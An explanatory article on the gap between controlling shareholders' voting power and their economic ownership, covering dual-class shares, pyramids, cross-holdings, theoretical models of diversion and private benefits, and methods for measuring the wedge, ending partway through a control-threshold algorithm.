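# The wedge between control rights and cash-flow rights: how it is measured and what it predicts

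## How votes and economic ownership come apart

In corporate finance, the wedge is the gap between an owner's share of a company's votes and the same owner's share of its profits and losses. The gap can exist because an ordinary share of stock combines two rights. The control right is a vote, which shareholders use mainly to elect the board of directors, which hires and dismisses the managers. The cash-flow right is a claim on whatever the company earns after paying its workers, suppliers and lenders. When every share carries one vote and people hold their shares directly, someone with 30 percent of the stock casts 30 percent of the votes and bears 30 percent of any loss. Founders and their lawyers have known for at least a century how to separate the two rights.

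### Managers, owners and controlling shareholders

In the best-known account of ownership without control, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the largest American companies had so many small shareholders that none of them could direct the business, and that control had passed to managers who owned very little of it. Means's *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931) had laid part of the groundwork by distinguishing three things that people lump together as owning a business: an interest in the enterprise, power over it, and the work of managing it. When a child inherits a company, for example, the child has the interest but a guardian has the power.

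His extreme case was the Pennsylvania Railroad. At the end of 1929, its largest shareholder held 0.34 percent of the stock, the twenty largest together held 2.7 percent, and no director held as much as 0.1 percent. A single small vote changes nothing, so shareholders either ignored the annual election or authorized a proxy committee to vote on their behalf. The managers picked the committee, so in practice they chose the directors who were supposed to supervise them.

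Managers in that position may build a bigger company than the shareholders want, or pay themselves too much. But they can lose their jobs. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 percent of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana, wrote to the other shareholders asking for their proxies and ousted the company's chairman, although the whole board had sided with the chairman. By Means's count, Rockefeller's candidates won 59 percent of all outstanding votes.

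In most countries, a large company typically has one shareholder, often a family, with enough votes to set policy, and family members frequently run the business themselves. Minority shareholders, meaning those without control, need protection from this controlling owner, even though together they may well hold most of the equity. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998) did much to shift attention to this conflict in *Corporate Ownership Around the World*. They concluded that the main problem in large companies around the world is keeping controlling shareholders from expropriating the minority, rather than keeping professional managers from building empires.

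Private benefits of control are gains that a controller makes at the minority shareholders' expense and does not share with them, such as a contract for a cousin's firm at a generous price or a business opportunity that the controller takes up privately. Tunneling is moving resources out of a company to benefit its controlling shareholder, for instance by selling land at half its value to a firm that the shareholder owns outright. A controller is entrenched when nobody can vote them out or buy them out. The entrenchment effect is the loss in firm value that follows when an entrenched controller acts for private gain.

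Researchers often look for such a loss in the market-to-book ratio, which is the market value of a firm divided by the book value of its assets. *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings* (Claessens, Djankov and colleagues, 2002) uses this ratio for 1,301 East Asian companies. If investors expect a controller to divert profits, they pay less for the shares and the ratio falls. The ratio also falls for other reasons, such as poor growth prospects.

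### Three devices and their arithmetic

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, grouped the ways to keep secure control with little equity into three types: dual-class shares, pyramids and cross-holdings. They showed that each can, in theory, reduce the controller's share of the cash flow to any fraction above zero without weakening control.

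With dual-class shares, a single company issues two classes of stock with different voting rights, and the founder keeps the class with more votes per share. In the extreme case, a company can attach every vote to 5 percent of its equity and sell the other 95 percent to the public with no votes. In 1925, neither the preferred stock nor four-fifths of the common stock of Dodge Brothers, the car maker, could vote for directors. According to Means, the investment bank Dillon, Read controlled the $130 million company through voting shares that represented less than $2.25 million.

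Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, uses a milder ratio, with one vote for each Class A share and ten for each Class B share, according to a filing published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors. Meta had 2,196,045,588 Class A and 342,377,716 Class B shares outstanding on April 24, 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's quarterly report to the American securities regulator. Class B makes up 13.5 percent of the shares and 60.9 percent of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, owns nearly all the Class B shares, according to the shareholders' statement in PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, which appears on a platform for institutional investors. At ten votes to one, the holder of the ten-vote shares keeps a majority as long as those shares make up more than one eleventh of all shares, about 9.1 percent. If the shares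 he sold turned into one-vote shares, Zuckerberg could sell nearly a third of his stake and still outvote all other shareholders combined.

A pyramid does the same work with one vote per share. The family controls a holding company, which controls a second company, and so on down to the company that owns the factories. Power passes down the chain undiminished, because whoever picks the board of the top company decides how it votes its stake in the next. Money comes up the chain in fractions. The family's cash-flow rights at the bottom are the product of the stakes along the way, so half the shares at each of three levels leave it with 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. (For the control side, researchers usually take the smallest stake in the chain, a convention with troubles of its own.)

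Suppose the bottom company is worth $800 million. The middle company owns half of it, a stake worth $400 million. The top company owns half of the middle company, so its share is $200 million, and the family owns half of the top company, so its share is $100 million. Outside shareholders at the three levels hold the other $700 million.

The Van Sweringen brothers, who assembled an American railroad system in the 1920s, used less than $20 million to control eight major railroads with combined assets of over $2 billion. Their money made up 51 percent of the capital of their first holding company, 8 percent of the next, 4 percent of the one after that, less than 1 percent of the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway, and a quarter of 1 percent of the Hocking Valley Railway beneath it. Means explained that bonds and non-voting preferred stock in the middle companies make the controlling owners' share of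 the capital shrink faster. At one level, the Alleghany Corporation, the brothers had control with only a large minority of the votes.

Cross-holdings are shares that companies of one group hold in each other. In a group of two identical companies, the controller might directly own a fraction *s* of each, while each company owns a fraction *h* of the other. Because the controller runs both boards, the controller also votes the cross-held shares, so control is secure once *s* + *h* reaches one half. If each company's own assets earn $1 and both companies pay out everything, each company's income *V* is its own dollar plus a fraction *h* of the other's income. This gives *V* = 1 + *hV*, or *V* = 1/(1 − *h*). The controller receives a fraction *s* of each company's income, so the controller's share of the cash flow is *s*/(1 − *h*).

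With *s* at 10 percent and *h* at 40 percent, the controller has full control of both companies and receives 16.7 percent of their profits. For that share to fall to 10 percent, the companies would have to hold 44.4 percent of each other, and the controller only 5.6 percent of each.

Actual corporate groups can combine direct stakes with cross-holdings. In the 1990s the Thai conglomerate Charoen Pokphand directly owned 33 percent of its listed company CP Feedmill and 9 percent of another, Bangkok Agro-Industrial. CP Feedmill owned a further 60 percent of Bangkok Agro-Industrial, which owned 5 percent of CP Feedmill. Bebchuk and colleagues, who describe the case, write that cross-holdings are said to be popular in Asia partly because they make it harder to see who controls each company.

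Dual-class shares and pyramids can also be combined, which widens the gap between votes and ownership. La Porta and colleagues give the example of Barrick Gold, a Canadian mining company. Its founder, chairman and chief executive, Peter Munk, had 79.7 percent of the votes but 7.3 percent of the capital in Horsham, a holding company that owned 16.3 percent of Barrick. His share of Barrick's cash flow through Horsham was therefore about 1.2 percent (7.3 percent of 16.3 percent).

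A voting trust, an older arrangement, gives trustees control of a company without requiring them to own any of its equity. Shareholders hand their votes to the trustees and keep certificates that entitle them to the dividends. The managers of the Pennsylvania Railroad used a voting trust to keep control of the $90 million Pennroad Corporation, while inviting the railroad's shareholders to supply the capital. Means noticed that large companies seldom used voting trusts. He suspected that this was because trustees have to accept their responsibilities in public, which people who want control may prefer not to do.

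### Why small stakes and secure control are a bad mixture

Shareholders in an ordinary company usually have one of two safeguards against mismanagement. When ownership is dispersed, managers own little stock and so lose little when they harm the company, but a rival can try to replace them through a proxy fight or a hostile takeover. When one person owns most of the equity, nobody can remove that person, but the size of the stake discourages waste, because a controller with 70 percent of the stock loses 70 cents of every dollar the company wastes.

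A controller with a small equity stake can have enough votes to rule out a proxy fight or a takeover, while other shareholders bear most of the cost of the controller's decisions. Bebchuk and colleagues call this a controlling-minority structure. Their central argument is that it combines the entrenchment of concentrated ownership with the weak incentives of dispersed ownership. In the three-level pyramid above, a family that takes $1 million out of the bottom company for itself loses $125,000 as a shareholder, for a net gain of $875,000. Bebchuk and colleagues also expect the damage to grow much faster than the stake shrinks, a result that depends on their model of the controller's choices.

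A controller who is tempted to take value from other shareholders may still be restrained. A family that plans to sell more shares later has reason to protect its reputation, because investors who expect to lose out will pay less. Company law can also limit what a controller takes. Yet controlling-minority structures are more common in countries where the law protects minority shareholders badly, which is where investors have most to fear from them. La Porta and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. Where the law is weak, a controller who loses control becomes an unprotected minority shareholder too, so controllers do everything they can to keep control.

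### How common the structures are

La Porta and colleagues surveyed the twenty largest listed companies in each of 27 wealthy economies, and a second sample of medium-sized companies worth $500 million or slightly more. Most of the data came from 1995 and 1996. When a company's main shareholder was another company, they looked up that company's shareholders, and so on, until they reached a family, a state, or a widely held firm, meaning one in which no shareholder had enough votes to count as controlling it. The results depend heavily on the share of votes that counts as control.

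| Companies in the survey by La Porta and colleagues | Votes that count as control | Widely held | Family-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | over 20% | 36% | 30% |
| Largest | over 10% | 24% | 35% |
| Medium-sized | over 20% | 24% | 45% |
| Medium-sized | over 10% | 11% | 53% |

Berle and Means's description of companies with dispersed shareholders still fitted Britain and the United States, the countries it is usually applied to. All twenty of the largest British companies were widely held, meaning that no shareholder controlled more than 20 percent of the votes, and so were sixteen of the twenty largest American ones. In Argentina, Greece, Austria, Hong Kong, Portugal, Israel and Belgium, hardly any of the largest companies were widely held.

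These figures, however, include controlling owners with no wedge, such as a family with 60 percent of both the votes and the equity. La Porta and colleagues found pyramids in 26 percent of the large companies that had a controlling owner. The share was 18 percent in countries with good legal protection for shareholders and 31 percent in the rest. Dual-class shares created only a small wedge on average. An owner needed 18.6 percent of a company's capital to get 20 percent of its votes, far more than the minimum that national laws would have allowed. Controlling owners may keep the extra equity to reassure the investors whose money they want. Cross-holdings were rare outside a few countries such as Sweden and Germany, but the survey will have missed some because it covered only shares that a sampled company owned in its own chain of controllers.

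The devices were much more common in East Asia. Claessens, Djankov and Lang (2000), in *The separation of ownership and control in East Asian Corporations*, examined 2,980 companies in nine economies and found that more than two-thirds had a single controlling shareholder. In all nine economies, controlling shareholders frequently held more voting rights than cash-flow rights through pyramids and cross-holdings. The gap was widest in family companies and small companies. If small companies elsewhere are similar, a survey of each country's twenty largest companies will understate the wedge.

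Even the East Asian figures are probably too low. Claessens and colleagues acknowledge in their 2002 article that data on listed companies alone miss control exercised through unlisted ones. At the end of 1996, Korea's three biggest business groups had 149 affiliated companies, of which only 41 were listed.

Western Europe lies somewhere between. In *The ultimate ownership of Western European corporations*, Faccio and Lang classed 44 percent of 5,232 companies in 13 countries as family-controlled and 37 percent as widely held. Widely held companies were more important in Britain and Ireland, and family-controlled companies were more important on the continent. Dual-class shares and pyramids added to the largest shareholders' control in Western Europe too.

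American companies have wedges too, though mostly small ones. Villalonga and Amit, in *How Are U.S. Family Firms Controlled?*, studied 515 large companies between 1994 and 2000 and found founding families in about 40 percent of them, as large shareholders, officers or directors. These families owned on average 15.3 percent of the shares and 18.8 percent of the votes, a gap of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 47 points at Meta. They were the only type of large shareholder whose control exceeded its equity. They gained the extra control mainly by holding more board seats than their votes alone would justify, but also through dual-class shares and voting agreements with other shareholders. They rarely used pyramids.

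## What theory says a controller with little equity will do

Most theory about the wedge concerns what a controller does when the gains are private and the losses are shared. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) begins with an owner who runs a company, personally benefits from some of its spending, and then sells part of the equity to outsiders.

An owner might spend company money on a handsome office, a bigger computer than the work requires, or supplies from a friend's firm. A sole owner pays the full dollar for each dollar spent this way, and stops when another would be no more satisfying than a dollar of personal wealth. After selling 5 percent of the stock, the owner pays only 95 cents and so spends a little more. In general, an owner with a fraction *a* of the equity pays *a* dollars for each dollar of company money spent. Jensen and Meckling assumed that the outsiders'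 shares carry no votes, so their owner keeps full control however small *a* becomes. Their model therefore describes a founder with dual-class shares better than a hired manager whom shareholders can vote out.

If buyers expect the owner to waste company money after selling, they pay less for the stock, and the owner bears the loss. Suppose a company is worth $100 million under a sole owner, and buyers expect the owner to waste $10 million on comforts after selling 80 percent. They will pay 80 percent of $90 million, or $72 million. The owner's remaining shares are worth $18 million, which leaves the owner with $90 million in total and the whole $10 million loss. A controller who finds new ways of taking value after outsiders have paid full price avoids most of that loss.

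Jensen and Meckling thought the conflict over an owner's effort was more important than the one over perquisites. An owner with little equity left may stop looking for profitable ventures, because finding them and learning new technologies is hard work. This loss would be difficult to detect because it leaves no suspicious transaction.

### Projects, assets and the sale of control

Bebchuk and colleagues applied this reasoning to larger decisions. Suppose a controller can choose between two projects, and the worse one is worth *L* less in total but gives the controller an extra private benefit of *b*. Total value here includes the private benefit, so the cash flow that all the shareholders divide is lower by *L* + *b*. The controller gains *b*, loses *a*(*L* + *b*) as a shareholder, and therefore picks the worse project whenever

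*L* < ((1 − *a*)/*a*) × *b*.

Suppose a controller must choose between two projects. The worse one is worth $100 million, including $3 million that goes to the controller privately, and the better one is worth $120 million with no private benefit. With half the equity, the controller would get $51.5 million from the worse project and $60 million from the better one, and so would choose the better one. With a tenth of the equity, the controller would get $12.7 million from the worse project and $12 million from the better one, and so would give up $20 million of total value to gain $700,000.

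The same formula applies to decisions about the company's size. When someone offers to buy an asset for more than it is worth to the company, a controller who refuses gives up the excess, *L*, but keeps the asset's private benefit. The controller will also have the company overpay for a new asset by the same margin. The table gives the limits for a project with an extra private benefit of 3 percent and an asset with a private benefit of 5 percent. Bebchuk and colleagues calculated the rows for 50 and 10 percent, and the others follow from their formula.

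| Controller's share of equity | (1 − *a*)/*a* | How much more the better project must be worth | How far above its value an asset must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 3% | 5% |
| 25% | 3 | 9% | 15% |
| 12.5% (three-level pyramid) | 7 | 21% | 35% |
| 10% | 9 | 27% | 45% |
| 5% | 19 | 57% | 95% |

The multiplier (1 − *a*)/*a* climbs faster and faster as the stake shrinks. Going from 50 percent of the equity to 49 raises it by 0.04, while going from 10 percent to 9 raises it by 1.1. The damage should grow faster still, because a controller with less equity makes more bad decisions and the additional ones are worse than those before. If losses of every size are equally likely to come up, the expected cost rises with the square of the multiplier. It would then be 81 times as high at 10 percent as at 50 percent. (With no equity at all, the formula sets no limit on the loss that a controller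 would accept.)

Bebchuk and colleagues therefore expect these companies to hold on to cash, pay small dividends and grow into conglomerates, unless something other than the controller's own incentives stops them.

Selling control is more complicated, because the law may decide who shares in the price. In some legal systems, a controller can sell a controlling block at a premium and keep all of it. The block is worth *a* times the cash flow plus the private benefits, so it goes to whoever would get the largest total. Suppose a company is worth $100 million under its present controller, including $5 million of private benefits, and the controller owns 10 percent. The block is worth $14.5 million to this controller. A looter would cut the company's value to $80 million but take $15 million of that privately, so the block is worth $21.5 million to the looter. The sale goes through, and the minority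 shareholders' stake drops from $85.5 million to $58.5 million. If the block were half the equity, it would be worth $52.5 million to the present controller and $47.5 million to the looter, and there would be no sale.

Other systems require the buyer to offer every shareholder the same terms. This rule keeps out the looter, but also some buyers who would run the company better. The present controller now has to get at least $14.5 million for the 10 percent stake alone, so a buyer must be able to make the company worth $145 million. A controller with 20 percent of the equity, and private benefits worth a quarter of the company, would reject any buyer who could not at least double the company's value.

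A founder who needs money and wants to keep control could also borrow. The Reichmann family financed its Canadian property company, Olympia and York, largely through debt, while the Bronfmans, another Canadian family, relied more on outside shareholders. Bebchuk and colleagues think debt may well be the less harmful choice. Lenders are owed a fixed sum, so an owner with all the stock and no risk of default bears the full cost of every bad decision. Lenders also write restrictions into the loan contract and can seize assets if the company breaks them. Debt's advantage shrinks as default becomes likely, because the owner is then risking some of the lenders' money. Banks with close ties to a family's business group may not be strict lenders.

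### How much a controller diverts

These calculations assume a private benefit of fixed size. In *Investor Protection and Corporate Valuation*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues let the controller choose its size. Their controller, the "entrepreneur", has complete control of a company and owns a fraction *a* of its equity. Before paying dividends, the entrepreneur diverts a share *s* of the profits, perhaps through a high salary, a cheap loan or a deal with a privately owned firm. Much of this is legal in most countries, but it is expensive because the entrepreneur has to set up intermediary companies and take legal risks. Each additional dollar costs more to divert than the last.

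If an entrepreneur owns a fraction *a* of the equity and diverts a share *s* of profit at a cost *c*, the entrepreneur receives *a*(1 − *s*) + *s* − *c* from each dollar of profit. Diverting another dollar brings in that dollar, minus the cost of diverting it, but forfeits *a* dollars of dividends. The entrepreneur therefore diverts until the marginal cost equals 1 − *a*. An entrepreneur with 10 percent of the equity stops when taking one more dollar costs 90 cents, and one with half the equity stops when it costs 50 cents.

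Stronger legal protection, which La Porta and colleagues denote by a higher *k*, raises the marginal cost of diversion. In one version of the model they set *c* = ½*ks*², which makes the marginal cost *ks* and the diverted share (1 − *a*)/*k*. When the law is weak, with *k* at 2, an entrepreneur who owns a tenth of the equity diverts 45 percent of profits, and one who owns half diverts 25 percent. With *k* at 10, the figures are 9 and 5 percent. Better law reduces diversion and also makes the entrepreneur's stake matter less. La Porta and colleagues could derive the second result only for this cost formula, and it may not hold for others.

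Part of the diverted money is wasted, and the rest goes to the entrepreneur. In the 45 percent case, the entrepreneur spends about 20 cents of each dollar of profit on getting the money out and keeps about 25. Outside investors lose the whole 45 cents, and La Porta and colleagues define the company's value from the outside investors' point of view. A low share price can therefore make a wedge look more costly to the economy as a whole than it is.

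Cutting the stake from 50 percent to 10 makes diversion 1.8 times as large in this model, while the multiplier in the project formula grows ninefold. Diversion grows less because its cost rises with the amount diverted. This model is probably more realistic for fees and loans, which controllers can adjust by degrees and which are harder to hide when large. The project formula probably suits all-or-nothing choices better, such as whether a family keeps or sells a newspaper it enjoys owning.

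La Porta and colleagues assume that the entrepreneur has complete control, so votes do not appear in their formula. They model the incentive effect, which is the gain in firm value when a large owner bears more of the results. To find the entrenchment effect, a researcher has to compare owners with similar equity but different voting power.

### Why a costly structure might survive

Dennis Sheehan, a finance professor whose comment appears with the paper by Bebchuk and colleagues, suspected that a wedge could destroy a lot of value in principle but destroyed little in practice. That would help explain why so many companies have one. In his own research on American companies, majority shareholders often held 60, 70 or 80 percent of the stock when 50.1 percent would have secured control. He also pointed to Thermo Electron, which had spun off about 25 subsidiaries and kept control of them. Its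 shares sold for less than its stakes in those subsidiaries were worth, which he took as a hint that the minority shareholders were gaining at the parent's expense.

Reputation may explain some of this restraint. Menatep, a Russian firm, had been accused of stripping profits from the subsidiaries of the oil company Yukos. When it acquired another oil company, shares in one of that company's subsidiaries fell sharply. But the threat of a lower share price does little to deter a controller who no longer needs outside money.

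In Bebchuk's own explanation, a wedge can arise even when it is inefficient. Suppose a controller with half the equity could give up a lock on control, which would raise the company's cash flow by $18 million but cost the controller $10 million in private benefits. The net gain would be $8 million, but the controller would receive only $9 million of the extra cash flow and so lose $1 million overall. If such a controller needs new capital, the obvious solution is to sell shares with few or no votes, which raises money without giving up control. Founders going public face a similar choice, because when private benefits are large, leaving control open invites rivals to seize it to get those benefits.

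### When one share should carry one vote

Economists in the 1980s approached the question through takeovers, asking which voting structure would give control of a company with dispersed shareholders to whoever would run it best. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart gave one of the first formal answers in 1988. *One Share* (Burkart and Lee, 2008), a survey of the theory, explains their answer.

In a simple example, two bidders compete for control of a company with 100 shares. Under an honest bidder, who takes no private benefits, each share will yield $10, so the company is worth $1,000. Under a rival, each share will yield $8 and the rival takes $100 in private benefits, for a total of $900. If all 100 shares vote, the rival can pay at most $9 a share, the $8 yield plus $1 of private benefit, and the honest bidder wins. If only 20 shares vote, the rival can spread the $100 over those 20 and offer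 up to $13 for each. The rival then wins, and the owners of the 80 non-voting shares have stock worth $8 a share instead of $10. In a contest like this, one share, one vote always gives control to the bidder under whom the company has the highest total value.

Harris and Raviv (1988), in *Corporate Governance*, also derived conditions under which one share, one vote, combined with simple majority rule, is best for society. They found that an entrepreneur free to choose would instead issue one security with all the votes and another with all the cash flow, because concentrated votes can make the losing bidder more aggressive and force the winner to pay more. If the honest bidder above also enjoyed $200 of private benefits, it would win in either case. But with 20 voting shares, it would have to pay $13 for each one instead of $10, and the shareholders would collect an extra $60. Harris and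 Raviv (1989), in *The Design of Securities*, found that a single class of voting stock maximizes firm value when private benefits tempt people to seek control even at the company's expense.

The takeover result assumes competing bidders, but Burkart and Lee cite a study of American tender offers between 1971 and 1990 in which 62 percent of the contests involved a single bid. A small shareholder who expects a bid to succeed will not sell for less than the shares will be worth afterwards. The bidder therefore makes no profit on the shares it buys and may not bid, even when the takeover would be worthwhile. Non-voting stock may encourage good takeovers in this case. The bidder has fewer voting shares to buy, so it ends up with a smaller equity stake and more reason to extract private benefits, which can pay for the bid. Burkart and Lee conclude that a general requirement of one share, one vote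 could do harm in companies with dispersed shareholders.

They find the theory much clearer for companies that already have a controller, as is usual when there is a wedge. The buyer has to negotiate with the controller, and everyone else's votes have no effect on the sale, even if every share has one. One share, one vote makes the bad sales described earlier less likely, because the controller has to own more of the company and so bears more of the consequences, but it cannot rule them out.

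### The case for a protected founder

Weakening a controller gives more power to managers, who also have private interests. Burkart and Lee regard this as the basic dilemma. Extra votes make a large owner better able to supervise managers on behalf of all shareholders, but also better able to take value from the other shareholders. They argue that a rule against unequal votes makes sense only if something else, such as a strong board or an active takeover market, disciplines managers at least as well as the large owner would.

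One argument for founder control concerns projects that are slow to show results. Suppose a founder can choose between a project worth $80 million that shows results within a year and one worth $100 million that will look like a failure for three years. Investors cannot tell the slow project from a real failure. A founder who might lose control in the meantime has good reason to choose the quick project, which leaves the company worth $20 million less. A founder with secure control can choose the slow one. Unlike a private benefit, the gain goes to every shareholder in proportion to equity.

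Secure control may also encourage people to make investments that are valuable only inside one company. A founder might not spend ten years mastering an unusual manufacturing process, or building relationships with suppliers who deal with nobody else, if new owners could then dismiss the founder and keep the profits. Managers threatened with a takeover can also try to deter bidders by taking steps that reduce the company's value.

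The wedge may also affect whether a company gets funded at all. Burkart and Lee point out that entrepreneurs who fear losing control may avoid the stock market, use a worse source of finance or give up good projects. Some economists make a related argument for pyramids, as a way to finance new firms. Even if a wedge costs outside investors something, everyone may still be better off than if the company never grew.

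These arguments all favor secure control, but a founder who owned most of the equity would have that without a wedge. Founders accept a small stake because they lack the money to hold a large one or do not want to risk it all in a single company. Secure control also protects a founder whose slow project really is a failure, and a founder with 5 percent of the equity bears only 5 percent of the loss from continuing it. The case for a wedge is therefore strongest when the founder knows much more than investors do and has few opportunities for private gain, though both conditions can change as a company ages.

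### Predictions that researchers can test

People who think a wedge mainly gives the controller private benefits should expect different outcomes than people who think the advantages of secure control outweigh its drawbacks.

| What to observe | If private benefits dominate | If secure control is worth its price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm value when the controller has more votes and the same equity | Lower | The same or higher, especially in young companies whose plans are hard to judge |
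| Firm value when the controller has more equity and the same votes | Higher, most of all where the law is weak | Less sensitive to the stake |
| Use of cash | Small dividends, overpriced acquisitions, refusal to sell assets | Heavy investment that later proves profitable |
| Deals with the controller's other companies | Terms that favor the controller, especially where the stake is small | Ordinary market terms |
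| Sale of control | A large premium for the controlling block | A small premium |
| Removal of the wedge | A rise in the price of the ordinary shares | A fall in the price, or cuts to long-term projects |

Small dividends at companies with a wedge are weak evidence that controllers are misusing cash, because a founder building something valuable would also hold on to it. Researchers need to look at later profits to tell the two cases apart. Low share prices are ambiguous too. If Bebchuk is right that controllers create wedges where private benefits are already large, weak legal protection for investors could be causing both the wedge and the low price.

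## Measuring the wedge: differences, ratios and thresholds

To test these predictions, researchers need to measure the wedge at each company. They start with shareholder registers, which list how many shares and votes each shareholder holds. Suppose company A holds 25 percent of company B, a father holds 18 percent of A, and his two children hold 6 percent each. Every share carries one vote, and small investors hold the rest.

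The researcher first has to decide which shareholders to count as one owner. The Korean Fair Trade Commission, which collects unusually complete records, sorts the shareholders of large business groups into seven types, including the family owner, relatives, affiliated companies and group officers. Studies of family control usually add relatives' shares together, which gives this family 30 percent of A. Counting only the father would give 18 percent, below the 20 percent threshold for control that many studies use, and would miss the family's control of B.

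The family holds 30 percent of A, which holds 25 percent of B, so its cash-flow rights in B are 7.5 percent (30 percent of 25 percent). Most studies measure control by the weakest-link rule, which takes the smallest voting stake in the chain, here 25 percent. They do so because the family's control of B should be no stronger than its control of A. The family's wedge in B is therefore 17.5 percentage points as a difference (25 minus 7.5) and 3.3 as a ratio (25 divided by 7.5). If the family held only 12 percent of A, the rule would put its control of B at 12 percent.

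If the family also buys 5 percent of B directly, its cash-flow rights rise to 12.5 percent and its control rights to 30 percent, because the rule adds direct votes to those held through the chain. The difference is still 17.5 points, but the ratio falls to 2.4.

### Which measure fits which theory

The direct stake should make the family behave better. If the family already runs B, the extra votes gain it nothing, but it now bears 12.5 cents of every dollar B loses instead of 7.5 cents. The difference between control rights and cash-flow rights does not reflect this change because the purchase adds five points to both.

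| | Stake through A only | With a direct 5% of B |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow rights | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| Control rights, weakest link | 25% | 30% |
| Difference | 17.5 points | 17.5 points |
| Ratio | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Cost at which diverting another dollar stops paying | 92.5 cents | 87.5 cents |
| Multiplier in the project formula, (1 − *a*)/*a* | 12.3 | 7 |

The last two rows come from theories of how controllers behave and assume that the family has full control. If a researcher records full control as 100 percent, each measure matches one of the models. The difference becomes 1 − *a*, the point where the entrepreneur in La Porta and colleagues' model stops diverting profits. The ratio becomes 1/*a*, and subtracting one gives the multiplier that Bebchuk and colleagues use for choices between projects. So the difference suits fees and loans that a controller can adjust by degrees, and the ratio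 suits all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to sell a subsidiary.

Researchers rarely record control as 100 percent, however. If they measure it by the weakest link in the ownership chain, which is 25 percent here, the ratio of control rights to cash-flow rights, minus one, is 2.3. It would be 12.3 if they recorded the family as having full control.

Each measure can also rank owners oddly. An owner with 90 percent of the votes and 50 percent of the equity has the same difference, 40 points, as one with 60 percent of the votes and 20 percent of the equity. Both have secure control, but the second owner bears much less of any loss and has a multiplier of 4 instead of 1. The ratio distinguishes them, at 1.8 and 3, but it is higher still, at 4, for an owner with 4 percent of the votes and 1 percent of the equity, who probably controls nothing.

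The choice matters most when cash-flow rights are close to zero. Suppose the family keeps 25 percent of the control of B while its equity shrinks:

| Cash-flow rights | Difference | Ratio | Ratio turned upside down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 17.5 points | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| 2.5% | 22.5 points | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.25% | 24.75 points | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 25 points | undefined | 0 |

As a family's equity stake falls toward zero, the difference approaches its share of the votes, so for an owner with no equity it measures only control. The ratio grows without limit, so a few extreme companies can dominate an average. If nine companies have a ratio of 2 and a tenth has a ratio of 100, the mean is 11.8. The ratio also magnifies small errors in the registers. For a family with 25 percent of the votes, recording its equity as 0.2 percent instead of 0.25 percent raises the ratio from 100 to 125.

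The ratio of cash-flow rights to control rights is between 0 and 1 for any owner whose control rights are at least as large as their cash-flow rights. But it is zero for every owner with control rights and no cash-flow rights, whether they have a quarter of the votes or all of them.

The theories differ here too, because the project formula sets no limit on the loss, while in the diversion model rising costs still limit how much the controller diverts. With strong legal protection (*k* at 10), a controller with no equity diverts 10 percent of profits, only slightly more than the 9 percent diverted by a controller who owns a tenth of the equity.

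A study can avoid choosing between a difference, a ratio and a threshold by entering control rights and cash-flow rights separately in a regression, which estimates how firm value varies with each while holding the other constant. This works only if the two are not too closely correlated across the owners in the sample.

### Cash-flow rights when companies own each other

Multiplying stakes down a chain works only when the chain has an end. If B also holds 10 percent of A, money can circulate between A and B.

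Suppose B pays out a dollar. The family receives 5 cents directly and A receives 25 cents. When A pays out its 25 cents, 7.5 cents go to the family and 2.5 cents return to B. After one round the family has 12.5 cents, and B has 2.5 cents to pay out again. The family's total is therefore 12.5/(1 − 0.025), or 12.8 cents.

Almeida, Park and colleagues (2011), in *The structure and formation of business groups*, used this reasoning to measure ownership in Korean family groups, known as chaebols, which can contain dozens of companies. For a group of any size, the formula is

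*u* = *f*(*I* − *S*)⁻¹.

Here *f* is a row listing the family's direct stake in each company, and *u* is a row listing its total cash-flow rights in each. *S* is a table of the companies' stakes in each other, with company *i*'s share of company *j* in row *i* and column *j*. *I* is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The family receives *f* from the first round of payments, *fS* from the second, *fS*² from the third, and so on. The inverse adds up all the rounds, provided that some money leaves the loop each time.

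In the example, *f* is (0.30, 0.05), and *S* has 0.25 for A's stake in B and 0.10 for B's stake in A. The formula gives the family 31.3 percent of A's cash flow and 12.8 percent of B's. Without B's stake in A, the family would get 30 and 12.5 percent, so this small cross-holding makes much less difference than the 40 percent cross-holdings in the earlier two-company group.

Ownership loops are common in Korea, although the law there prohibits two companies in a chaebol from owning each other's shares. A quarter of Almeida and colleagues' yearly company records from 1998 to 2004 involved a loop, usually through three companies.

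### Moving the control threshold

Before recording a wedge, researchers must decide whether the company has a controlling owner. If control requires 20 percent of the votes, the family in the example (with its direct stake, and without the loop) controls A, where it holds 30 percent. It therefore also casts A's votes in B, which brings its share of the votes there to 30 percent. The researchers would record B as a family-controlled company with a wedge of 17.5 percentage points.

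If the researcher raises the threshold to one third, the family no longer counts as controlling A, and its votes in B also fall short. The researcher then classifies B as widely held, with no controlling owner and so no wedge, even though its ownership has not changed.

Sometimes a higher threshold changes which owner counts as controlling. In an example from Faccio and Lang, a family owns 15 percent of one company, which owns 20 percent of another. At a 10 percent threshold, the family controls the second company through a pyramid. At 20 percent, the first company counts as widely held and becomes the second company's controlling owner.

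Almeida and colleagues avoid picking one threshold by asking how high it could go before the family lost control. They make two assumptions. A family controls a company if it has at least a fraction *T* of the votes, and its votes are its own plus those of all the other companies it controls. In symbols, company *i* belongs to the controlled set *C*(*T*) if

*fᵢ* + Σ *sⱼᵢ* ≥ *T*,

where *fᵢ* is the family's direct stake in company *i*, *sⱼᵢ* is company *j*'s stake in company *i*, and the sum covers every other company *j* in the controlled set. The highest *T* at which a company still belongs to the set is its critical control threshold.

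A computer can find the set by elimination:

1. Choose a threshold and list every company that the family might control.
2. For each company, add the family's direct votes to the votes of the other companies on the list.
3. Remove any company where the total is below the threshold.
4. Recalculate without the votes of the removed companies, and repeat until no more drop out.
5. Raise the threshold and start again.

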